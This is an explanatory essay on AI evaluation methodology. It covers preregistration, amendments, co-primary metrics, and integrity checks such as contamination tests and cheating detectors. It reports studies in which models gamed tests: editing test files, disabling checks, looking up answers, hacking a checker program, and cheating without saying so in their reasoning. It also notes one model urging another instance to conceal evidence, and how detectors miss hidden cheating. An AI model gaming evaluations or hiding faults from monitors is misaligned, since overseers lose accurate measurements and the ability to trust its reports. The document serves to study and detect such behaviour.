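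But a hash doesn't show when a plan was written. An evaluator could see the results, write a plan to suit them and then hash it, and the hash would still match the plan. Git commits have dates, but these come from the author's computer, and someone with full control of a private repository can rewrite its history. Tallam, who recorded a decision rule in a private repository two days before a run, acknowledges that the timing is only the author's assertion. Tallam later deposited the files in a public archive and regards this as making the dates checkable. Readers can inspect the dates there, but a deposit made after the run can't prove that they are right.

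An independent timestamp closes most of this gap. The evaluator sends the hash to an outside authority, which signs it together with the current time and never needs to see the plan. The developer of a tool called PRML describes this process on the fundraising site Manifund. The user puts nine items about the evaluation into a file, PRML hashes the file and obtains a timestamp, and anyone can later check the receipt on their own machine.

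The developer claims only that PRML proves the pass mark was set before the result, not that the result is correct. Even this claim is slightly too strong, because a timestamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time, and someone may have run the evaluation privately before then. PRML can't yet tie a plan to the records of a particular run, though the developer is seeking $13,000 to add this. An evaluator could also timestamp ten secret plans, each with a different primary metric, and reveal only the one that gave a favorable result. A registry that publishes every plan makes this much harder.

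### Amendments and deviations

Even a careful evaluator may have to depart from the plan. A change recorded before the evaluator sees any results, such as a switch to a newer release of the harness after it crashes on its first test, is an amendment, and the amended plan becomes the standard for judging the evaluation. A departure discovered after scoring, such as 12 tasks having run with the wrong time limit, is a deviation. The plan stays the same, and readers have to judge how much the deviation matters.

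A good plan says how to handle foreseeable problems. During Xu and Chen's second study, their account ran out of money, so the computing service shut down their machine and they had to continue on another. They had already registered a rule for a change of graphics processor, which they followed by repeating a consistency check and rerunning 900 calls for each of three models. The outputs were identical token for token, so they kept the results as confirmatory.

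Their fourth study tested whether an automatic prompt search treats rare answers worse when the examples it learns from are unbalanced. The plan required them to hash the exact text of every request and log the hashes before a certain stage. Their code instead saved each hash just before sending the request, and nobody committed the list in time. They disclosed this in an addendum before that stage began, describing it as a change that affected no request or analysis, and did not record it as a deviation.

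After the results were in, Codex, an AI coding tool, pointed out in a review that Xu and Chen's own rules counted any departure from a registered procedure as a deviation, and that any deviation made every claim in the study "descriptive only". They accepted this and reran the analysis. It produced the same 8,426 numbers, but they withdrew the verdicts, including those on the 5 of 12 claims that had met their criteria. The other three studies kept their status.

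A researcher who decides which deviations are harmless after seeing the results has the same freedom that preregistration was meant to remove. That is a reason for the penalty, even though it looks out of proportion to a missing list that changed no result. A better plan would have listed in advance which deviations cancel a verdict (a different scorer, for example) and which need only a note. Xu and Chen acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading knowing the outcome, though in their case it went against them.

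A deviation can also go unnoticed in code. Tallam ran the self-description experiment as a pilot to decide whether a larger study was worthwhile. The registered rule required the lower limit of the confidence interval to exceed 0.30 on at least one of two metrics for both the OpenAI model and the Anthropic model. The program that produced the verdict used a weaker rule, under which one passing combination of model and metric was enough to go ahead. All four combinations passed easily, with lower limits between 0.72 and 0.94, so the mistake did not change the verdict. If only one company's model had passed, the program would have returned a go-ahead for a study that the registered rule blocked.

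Tallam corrected the program 42 seconds after recording the verdict and disclosed the order of events. Registering the analysis code along with the plan, and testing it on invented results that ought to fail, would have caught the error earlier. The rule also left open which of two metrics to use. Tallam later noticed that one of them, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into another, is sensitive to answer length. One model's answers had shrunk from an average of 1,580 characters to 318. For the larger study, Tallam made the other metric primary and the edit count secondary.

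Sometimes the error is in the registered method itself. Serval originally gave each line of the model's output a single error label, so a counting mistake could hide an arithmetic mistake on the same line. After an outside review, Serval replaced this scorer, recalculated all the results and listed the old values in an appendix. In a follow-up experiment, Serval registered a statistical test for independent groups although both conditions used the same starting seeds. It reported the result of that test next to that of the correct one and called the choice a design error. Correcting a faulty measure is better than keeping it only because it was in the plan, but the correction only works if readers can see both versions.

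It is also sometimes unclear what counts as "before the results". Serval specified one test after looking at preliminary runs of 3 of the 20 seeds in the final sample, so it did not call that test preregistered. The result still held in the other 17 seeds and on a second machine.

An amendment can be properly recorded and still make success easier. The PRML developer had promised on Manifund to stop investing in the project unless another evaluation framework adopted it by 1 December 2026. In August the developer announced that the deadline had moved to 1 February 2027 and that a paying customer would also count. The change was made openly and before either deadline, but it made the condition easier to meet. A long list of amendments can also make it hard to see how a plan changed. Lu and colleagues list 147 for their audit, each with a timestamp, and few readers will work through them all.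 A short statement of whether the primary metric changed, and when, would be more useful.

### PREP-Eval and Evaluation Cards

Two recent frameworks include these decisions in the record of an evaluation. PREP-Eval covers what happens before and during the evaluation, and Evaluation Cards covers what readers can find out afterwards.

In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to define success in phase 1, in terms of metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates. Evaluators specify the analysis in phase 2 and submit the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of phase 3, before any pilot tests or data collection. One of the six worked examples is a choice between two face-recognition systems, which is similar to the problem of A and B.

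The protocol is deliberately flexible. Carro and colleagues describe the design and plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators may return to an earlier phase if they find a problem. This is a little too flexible for a primary metric. At the start of phase 5, evaluators explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. Such a change is a deviation because the data have already been collected. Evaluators must explain it, but they could still choose the headline metric at that point.

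The protocol outline also does not require evaluators to name a single primary metric. An evaluator can name one in the phase 3 registration, with a specification like the one for A and B and a statement that later exploration cannot replace it.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each published score through up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that combines several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the metric. In the paper's example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced mathematics questions of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The cards show when two developers who both say "MATH" are talking about different questions.

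The cards also show how little information usually accompanies a score. Reuel and colleagues applied them to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a setting for how the model generated its answers, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one organisation reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

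Readers could learn from a complete card which accuracy was reported, but not whether the evaluator chose it in advance. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, to which a card can link. So far there may be few preregistrations to link to. The PRML developer reports on Manifund that the cards' preregistration field was filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks. The developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only 3. Both counts come from someone with a product to promote, but others can check the second against a published document-by-document record.

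### Claims that need several metrics

Some claims hold only if several measures all succeed. Drug regulators call such measures co-primary. For example, the claim "A solves more tasks than B and costs no more" is false even though A leads in clean passes, because A costs $4.00 per task and B costs $3.10.

Co-primary metrics don't need a stricter error rate, because the evaluator makes the claim only if every test succeeds. If any part of the claim is false, the chance of making it by mistake is no higher than the error rate of a single test. However, requiring every test to succeed raises the chance of missing a true result. If each of two independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With three tests it is 51%. To raise the chance to 80% with two tests, each needs a power of about 89%, which takes roughly 31%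 more tasks. The loss of power is smaller when the metrics tend to rise and fall together.

Xu and Chen used a requirement of this kind for a setting that ends a model's reasoning early to leave room for an answer. Their claim held only if the setting reduced the share of responses cut off and increased the share of readable answers, each by more than 5 points. The benchmark SmartSalesBench has three primary metrics, so it would need a similar rule before anyone could use it to declare an overall winner.

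In other evaluations each metric supports a separate claim, and the evaluator wants to make as many of the claims as the data allow. Two common methods keep the chance of even one false claim at 5% or less. In fixed-sequence testing, the evaluator registers an order for the claims, tests each in turn at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. With Holm's correction, the evaluator instead starts with the strongest result. If there are four claims, the smallest p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) must be no more than 0.05/4, the next no more than 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

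The two methods can support completely different claims from the same data:

| Registered order | p-value | Fixed sequence | Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.03 | Supported | Not supported |
| Claim 2 | 0.04 | Supported | Not supported |
| Claim 3 | 0.20 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Claim 4 | 0.01 | Not tested | Supported |

Under the fixed sequence, the first two claims succeed because 0.03 and 0.04 are below 0.05, but testing stops at 0.20, before the fourth claim. Under Holm's correction, only the fourth claim succeeds, because 0.01 is below 0.0125 but the next smallest value, 0.03, is above 0.0167. An evaluator who chose the method after seeing these values could therefore choose which claims succeed. A fixed sequence suits a plan with a primary metric, because the primary claim is tested first and the secondary claims are tested only if it succeeds. Holm's correction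 is better when no claim is more important than the others.

The result of Holm's correction also depends on which tests the evaluator groups together. Serval had 24 p-values in the original study, 15 of them significant before correction. Seven stayed significant when Serval treated all 24 as one group, and 11 did when each claim had its own group. Serval kept 7 as the main result because it had defined the smaller groups after calculating the first correction.

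Another option is a composite score, which combines several measures into one number. The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* allows this when no single measurement will do, provided the researchers define the formula in advance. Choosing the formula involves a judgement about what is worth more. Suppose the score for A and B is a weighted average of the clean pass rate and the saving on a budget of $5 per task. A has a pass rate of 60% and a saving of 20%, while B has 52% and 38%. With equal weights, B wins 45 to 40. A wins only if the pass rate gets more than about 69% of the weight, and changing the $5 budget would change that threshold.

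A composite that requires success on every part needs no weights, but it still doesn't show where each candidate fails. Zhang gave three models descriptions of an imaginary world in which a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration. The models had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict new situations, and Zhang also checked whether the set of rules was well organised. A trial counted as a success only if the model passed every part. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 3 of 5 trials, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.

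In Zhang's breakdown, the models had different weaknesses. Claude sometimes garbled a correct rule when restating it, and Gemini usually reverted to real physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed the organisation check in three. Without that check, GPT-5.5 would have come first with 5 out of 5, ahead of Claude with 3. Five trials per model are too few to establish either ranking. In another of Zhang's imaginary worlds, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, the composite omitted the organisation check. The models' 0 successes in 15 trials there are therefore not directly comparable with their 6 in 15 here.

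## What integrity-oriented metrics measure

The registered plan for agents A and B specifies how to calculate A's lead, but that lead means little if A found answers online and nobody noticed. Integrity-oriented metrics give evidence about such problems.

One way to tell integrity-oriented metrics from outcome metrics is to consider what a worse score would mean. An agent looks worse if it fails more tasks. If the log captures 60% of its steps instead of 99%, the agent looks no better or worse, but readers know less about what it did.

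### Contamination, test recognition, scorers and logs

A contamination test looks for signs that a model had access to the answers. The training data may have included the benchmark's questions, or the agent may find a solution during the evaluation. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, treats these as separate problems because an agent with internet access can look up answers that appeared after its release.

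Evaluators can test for answer lookups by blocking the source. CAISI's *Background*, an account of earlier cases, mentions that Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers. When the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate reference material.

Contamination in training is harder to find. Searching the training data for the exact text of test questions misses reworded copies, as Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) point out in *BaitBench*. Evaluators can also compare a model's score on the public test with its score on fresh questions. BaitBench allows such a comparison by giving AI agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public to the hidden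 set was 25 percentage points in runs judged to be cheating and 0.5 points in the rest. But 69% of the runs judged honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden set, so a small gap does not show that a run cheated.

Evaluators also look for signs that a model recognises a test, for example by searching its written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in use, which makes the results misleading. It may also look for the answer key. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a model finding an encrypted set of answers.

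Counting remarks about being tested probably misses many cases, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, models similarly often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the cheating.

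Scorer agreement is a check on the grading. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa (κ), corrects for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Prasad and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether each run was cheating, and the judges agreed 93.6% of the time. They classed about 57% of runs as cheating, so guessing at that rate would have produced about 51% agreement, which gives a κ of about 0.87. On one of the three tasks, though, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%, and κ was only 0.52. Those figures imply about 87% agreement, but chance alone would have produced 72% because both judges called most runs honest. Even a high κ doesn't show that the judges are right, since both may make the same mistakes.

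A check that relies on the log is limited by how complete the log is. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, built a cheating detector that reads only the record of a run. It missed one cheating run because the script that prepared the training data was missing from the record. The logs captured 91% of A's steps and 99% of B's. If the gaps fell at random and each cheat took one decisive step, complete logs would raise A's flagged passes from 50 to about 55 and B's from 200 to about 202. That would not change the comparison, but the estimate doesn't hold for an agent that can switch off logging, because its gaps aren't random.

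Other checks test whether the test environment worked. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an agent that answers business questions from a company's database. Before scoring its answers, they looked for software errors, failed logins and early refusals. The faster of two model configurations gave up early in 73% of runs and failed this check. Under their framework, an evaluator should discard or rerun such a batch before interpreting its quality. They still compared its quality scores with those of the slower configuration, though they say the results are not a model benchmark. A single refusal rate can't separate refusals caused by a broken login, which are an integrity problem, from those caused by the model's caution, which are an outcome.

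### What CAISI found in its own logs

In 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the findings, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition does not depend on what the model understood. CAISI reasons that an unintended solution spoils the measurement even if no written rule forbade it.

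CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
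| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates pool results from different models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks, a rate of 1.0%, or five times the pooled figure. It found no other model doing so. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four successful lookups and o3 for the other.

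The high rate on CVE-Bench reflects the tasks as much as the agents. This version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI, which could not read every log by hand, had three AI models review each log using a list of known cheating methods for that benchmark and a category for anything else. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat. This makes false alarms unlikely among the reported successes, but the models may have missed other cheats.

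Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts at these tasks, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the test files, but the scorer restores those files before grading. Failed attempts reveal something about a model's tendencies but don't inflate its pass rate.

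AISI's study counted attempts to cheat on its hacking tasks. Every model it tested made at least one, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate is not comparable to CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench, even though both evaluations involve finding hidden strings. AISI also checks the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

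The two bodies also report different patterns across models. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating. CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Capable models may behave differently on a task with no honest solution than on one they can solve.

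### Older relatives in other fields

Internet companies run a similar check on A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product. If the split between the groups differs from the intended one by more than chance would explain, the test has a sample ratio mismatch. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* calls such a mismatch one of the most useful indicators of data quality problems. Suppose a company intends to split 10,000 users equally and gets 5,200 and 4,800. Each group's size has a standard deviation of 50, so the split is four standard deviations from the plan. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about one of every 16,000 tests.

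In one analysis, about 6% of A/B tests at Microsoft had a sample ratio mismatch, meaning that the split of users between groups differed from the planned split. Microsoft compares the mismatch to a fever because many faults can cause it. An AI evaluation can run a simpler check by counting scored runs. If each agent should have 1,000 and agent B has only 940, the evaluator needs to find out what happened to the other 60 before comparing pass rates, because agent B may have crashed on the hardest tasks, and leaving those out would inflate its pass rate.

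Psychologists use manipulation checks to find out whether an experiment created the condition it was meant to study. A researcher who wants to know how anxiety affects memory may try to make one group anxious, then ask everyone how anxious they feel. If the groups feel the same, a difference in memory is weak evidence about the effect of anxiety. In an AI evaluation that is supposed to run without internet access, an equivalent check is to try to reach an outside website from the test environment.

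Epidemiologists use negative controls, which are comparisons where the treatment should have no effect. For example, a flu vaccine study can compare death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people before flu season, when the vaccine can't yet prevent flu deaths. If the vaccinated people already die less often, they were probably healthier to begin with.

One BaitBench task works the same way. Its labels are random coin flips, so no honest method can predict them, and a score well above 50% on the public test reveals overfitting or cheating if the test is large enough. With 20 test items, the standard deviation from luck alone is about 11 percentage points, so a score of 60% could easily be luck. With 20,000 items it is about 0.35 points, so even 52% would be strong evidence of a problem.

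### Guardrail and diagnostic metrics

A **guardrail metric** must not get worse by more than a stated amount, regardless of the primary metric's result. For A and B, the evaluator could require that A cost at most $1.00 extra per task. Exceeding that limit would count against A, but the evaluation could still be sound.

A **diagnostic metric** helps explain a result. In Kolli and colleagues' evaluation, the slower configuration looked up the database's structure 6.4 times per run, compared with 0.77 for the faster one. The extra lookups may help explain why the slower configuration took 119 seconds on average and the faster one took 41, and they give the developers something to fix.

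Labels vary between sources, so it helps to classify a metric by what a bad value would lead someone to do. A failed guardrail is a reason not to adopt the agent, and a bad diagnostic value suggests where to repair it. A bad value on an integrity-oriented metric is a reason to repair or distrust the evaluation. By this test, the answer-extraction rate that *One-Eval* labels diagnostic is integrity-oriented, because a low rate casts doubt on the accuracy figure.

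Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, assign these roles explicitly. They describe the rule that the music service Spotify uses to decide whether to release a product change. All of the following must hold:

1. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, is shown to be no worse than a set margin allows.
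3. No success or guardrail metric is significantly worse, and neither is any "deterioration metric", such as the share of users who experience a crash.
4. No quality test, such as the one for sample ratio mismatch, finds a fault.

Spotify's integrity-oriented metrics are its quality metrics, which under this decision rule can block a release but never justify one by themselves. This is close to the second half of the rule on primary metrics, but Schultzberg and colleagues allow a metric to have several roles, and their decision rule doesn't explicitly prevent a quality metric from also being a success metric. Sample ratio mismatch would still make little sense as a success metric, because a more even split of users doesn't improve the product.

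As with co-primary metrics, each added test makes the rule more likely to reject a good change. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with two quality tests and two extra deterioration tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. At least one of the four gave a false alarm in about 18% of experiments. Dividing the 5% among all 14 deterioration and quality tests reduced this to about 1.4%, though stricter tests also miss more real faults. Adding many integrity checks to an AI evaluation involves the same trade-off.

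### Why a lower flag rate may hide more cheating

Suppose an agent cheats in a share c of its runs. The detector catches a share s of the cheating runs, called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. The share of all runs that it flags is:

flag rate = sc + f(1 − c)

Two more invented agents show how misleading this number can be. Agent C cheats in 10% of its runs, and the detector catches 90% of those cheating runs. Agent D cheats in 20% of its runs, but the detector catches 40% of them. The false-alarm rate is 2% for both.

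| Per 1,000 runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 100 | 200 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Cheating runs missed | 10 | 120 |
| Honest runs flagged | 18 | 16 |
| All flagged runs | 108 | 96 |

The detector flags 10.8% of C's runs and 9.6% of D's, so D looks slightly more honest even though it cheats twice as often. The detector's sensitivity can differ between agents. D may write down less of its reasoning, leave a less complete log, or use a trick that the detector's instructions don't mention.

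Checking the flagged runs by hand would not reveal the problem, because a reviewer would confirm 90 of C's 108 flags and 80 of D's 96, or 83% in both cases. The difference appears only among the runs the detector passed as honest. In a random sample of 100 such runs, a careful reviewer would expect to find about one cheating run by C and 13 by D.

If the evaluator knows s and f, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

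c = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Small errors in f matter most when cheating is rare. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating and the detector has C's error rates, it flags about 2.3% of runs, and nearly nine in ten of those flags are false. Because the rates CAISI reported were so low, its hand-checking of successful cheats was essential.

AISI describes its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. That is true only if missed cheating runs outnumber honest runs flagged by mistake. For agent C, the flag rate of 10.8% is above the true rate of 10%. AISI revised its monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cheating cases, which makes the description more plausible, but the range of possible true rates is still wide. GPT-5.4's flag rate of 14.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 22% if the monitor caught 60% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm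 rate, or about 11% if it caught 90% with a 5% false-alarm rate.

### What the rate is a share of

The choice of denominator can change how agents compare, even with a perfect detector. Across the seven agents in BaitBench, the two judges classed 57.1% of runs as cheating on average. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, while GPT-5.4 had 50.0%. But 99 of Kimi's 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the 79 runs in which Kimi engaged with the task, its rate was 46.8%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 50.0%. Both of Kimi's rates come from the same flagged runs, about 37 in total. Kimi appeared more honest than GPT-5.4 mostly because the lower rate includes runs with no recorded experiments in the denominator.

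The overall cheating rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The coin-flip task had a cheating rate of only 16.3%, partly because, under the judges' instructions, looking at the test answers was cheating only if the final solution used them. Excluding that task raises the overall rate from 57.1% to 77.5%.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a narrower denominator in *Countdown-Code*. Their main test is an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the program that checks its answer. Cheating is easy to identify because the program reports success even though the arithmetic is wrong. After training on examples, about 1.2% of which showed cheating, and then reinforcement learning in the game, one model cheated in 96% of its answers.

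To see whether such habits carried over to ordinary programming, Khalifa and colleagues used the HumanEval benchmark, showing each model up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A model could pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through an honest mistake, so an AI monitor looked for signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the visible tests. The monitor's agreement with human reviewers ranged from κ = 0.60 to κ = 0.81.

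They then divided the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. They chose the narrower denominator because a model too weak to pass any visible test would otherwise get a cheating rate of zero, whether or not it was honest.

Models can rank differently depending on whether cheating is measured per problem or per pass. Suppose one model passes the visible tests on 800 of 1,000 problems and cheats on 80 of those, while another passes 200 and cheats on 40 of those. The second model cheats half as often per problem but twice as often per pass. The rate per pass shows how much of a score to distrust, while the rate per problem is closer to how often a user would encounter cheating. A ranks below B on both rates, since flagged passes make up 5% of A's runs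 and 20% of B's, and 7.7% of A's passes and 27.8% of B's.

Kolli and colleagues found a similar effect with false statements. The faster configuration contradicted its own database results in 8 of 150 runs, and the slower one in 11 of 150. But the faster one returned real data in only 21% of runs, compared with 73% for the slower one. If all the contradictions occurred in runs that returned real data, the rates among those runs are about 25% for the faster configuration and 10% for the slower one, which reverses their order.

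### Comparing flags with an outside audit

The best way to estimate s and f is to compare a detector's flags with independent judgements of the same runs. Shi and colleagues did this with PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has 10 hours to train a small language model for a given test. The benchmark's auditors had judged whether the agent trained on test questions or used a forbidden model in 90 of its 91 runs. The detector in Open-Endedness Bench, which did not see these verdicts, flagged a run if it found at least one broken rule.

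It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating, a sensitivity of 91%. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 59% to nearly 100%.

The detector also flagged 12 or 13 of the 79 runs that the auditors had cleared (15% or 16%). Shi and colleagues' breakdown by task adds up to 23 flagged runs, but it is unclear whether these include the one run that the auditors had not ruled on. The match between flags and rulings varied by task. On BFCL, the detector flagged 10 runs and the auditors found cheating in 8, while on the other five tasks together, the detector flagged 13 and the auditors found cheating in only 3.

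Some of the unmatched flags may be correct, because the auditors looked for only two kinds of cheating, while the detector also counted others, such as repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the best result. Until someone checks those runs, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 16%. Estimates of how many runs cheated depend heavily on that rate. If the detector flagged 20% of runs on a new benchmark and its sensitivity were still 91%, the true cheating rate would be about 22% with no false alarms, but only about 7% with a 15% false-alarm rate.

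## Why integrity-oriented metrics should not be the primary metric

Suppose the comparison of A and B follows the registered plan. A solves 60% of the tasks cleanly and B solves 52%, so A is better. B's sponsor then publishes a report headed "B beats A by 8 points". In a footnote, the sponsor explains that the 8 points are the difference in log completeness. The log captured 99% of B's steps and 91% of A's.

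Every number in the report is correct, and a significance test would not reveal the trick. If each agent took 20 steps per task, the logging figures come from 20,000 steps per agent, and B's lead in logging is about 37 standard errors. A's lead in clean passes is also 8 points, but only about 3.6 standard errors. The figure of 37 is too high because steps within a run aren't independent. The difference in logging is still almost certainly real, but it isn't a difference in solving tasks.

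Readers who have the registered plan can catch this sponsor. They would have more trouble catching a sponsor who expected B to lose and registered log completeness as the primary metric from the start. A rule against using integrity-oriented metrics as the primary metric stops both sponsors. Four arguments support this rule, though one of them applies only to a switch made after the results.

### A complete record of a poor result

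The main claim is about what the agents can do, while an integrity-oriented metric describes the evaluation. Such a metric can't support the claim if a perfect score is compatible with any level of performance. For example, an agent could fail all 1,000 tasks and still get a perfect score for log completeness, because every failure was fully logged.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports a real case of excellent records and poor measurements. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model, the "observer", can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. Another model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each arithmetic problem, and the observer saw between a quarter and all of the steps. Before relying on its judgements, Zhu and Zhang required the observer to pass reliability tests with thresholds fixed in advance.

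The observer failed in both campaigns. In the first, it had to rank the same solutions twice in one session with a median correlation of at least 0.90, and the correlation was 0.40. In the second, which used a new ranking format, identical requests sent the next day had to agree at 0.99, and they reached 0.78. Yet the execution record over 52,988 request attempts was nearly perfect. Requests arrived, replies had the required format, and each request matched its frozen copy byte for byte. One cause of the failure was a bias that delivery figures can't reveal, in which the choice of label for "correct", A or B, affected the readings as strongly as the signal itself did.

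The study shows that an evaluation can score the maximum on one set of integrity measures and fail badly on another that is closer to the actual measurement. It would be odd to expect the first set to indicate anything about performance. The study is not a direct example of a sound evaluation with a bad result, because the tests that the observer failed were themselves integrity checks and the research stopped before it produced any outcome.

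An integrity check that every run passes may also test very little. In two audits described in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, all 45 control runs succeeded, but each control only had to copy a marker into a file and signal that it had finished, so their success confirms that the file system worked.

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) makes a similar distinction for journals and conferences that use AI to screen papers. She argues that the absence of plagiarism and fake citations is necessary for trusting a paper but is not sufficient evidence that the work is valid. She also opposes treating preregistration as a general sign of quality. By the same reasoning, an evaluator shouldn't cite a registered plan as evidence that A is the better agent.

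B's sponsor can reasonably reply that A's unlogged steps may hide cheating, so the log does bear on who won. But even if B had no undetected cheats, 80 of A's 600 clean passes (13%) would have to be undetected cheats to erase its lead. If the gaps in the log were random, they would hide only about five. If A could switch off logging, the evaluator might have to audit A's passes or withdraw the verdict, but neither step would raise B's count of 520 solved tasks.

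### Fewer faults, or fewer faults found

A count of detected faults depends on both how many faults there are and how well the evaluator looks for them. The two agents with similar flag rates, for example, cheated by very different amounts. If the count is the primary metric, an evaluator can lower it by looking less carefully, and a model can lower it by hiding its faults.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI models, raised the second possibility in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated on the same type of harness. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect such rates, so the rate depends partly on the test.

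METR found the openness of this misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents, the model had already tried to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule out such evasion, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

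METR is warning about future models and does not claim that any model has achieved a low rate by hiding. It praised OpenAI's openness in a post that OpenAI had to approve, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The share of flagged runs can fall from 10% to 4% between two versions of a model because the newer version cheats less or because the detector catches a smaller share of the cheating. With no false alarms, a drop in the detector's catch rate from 90% to 36% would produce this fall even if the cheating rate stayed constant.

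Log completeness has a similar weakness. Unless a separate system counts the agent's steps, a step missing from the log is also missing from the total, so the percentage stays high.

Outcome metrics also depend on how carefully the evaluator checks, since a weak test program accepts bad code and a lenient judge passes poor answers. But an evaluator has to run tests before there are any passes to report, and can report zero cheating without ever running a detector.

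That difference shrinks as detection improves. If the evaluator uses the same detector on both agents, measures its error rates separately for each agent, and has people check a sample of unflagged runs, the cheating rate may be as reliable as the pass rate. So this argument is strong against integrity figures as evaluators usually report them, but fairly weak against well-measured ones.

### Substitutes after a null result

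When the primary metric shows no clear difference (a null result), an evaluator looks for something else to report. Integrity-oriented metrics are convenient because there are many of them and they sound like virtues, so few readers will object to a report that leads with transparency.

There is also a good chance that at least one integrity measure will favour the losing agent. Suppose agents A and B really differ on five integrity measures, and each difference is equally likely to favour either agent, independently of the others. The chance that B leads on at least one is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help much here, because these differences are real.

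*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) had a null result on its primary metric and many other metrics that could have replaced it. The benchmark tests how well software agents use what happened in earlier sessions. In each of 60 test cases, the agent works on the same code in three sessions, and the third usually depends on a detail from an earlier one, such as the exact marker that a reviewer wanted in exported files. The primary comparison set a memory system that keeps raw records and organised notes against a simpler one that stores each event word for word. With three runs per case, the more elaborate system passed 95 of 180 runs and the simpler one 89, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.52).

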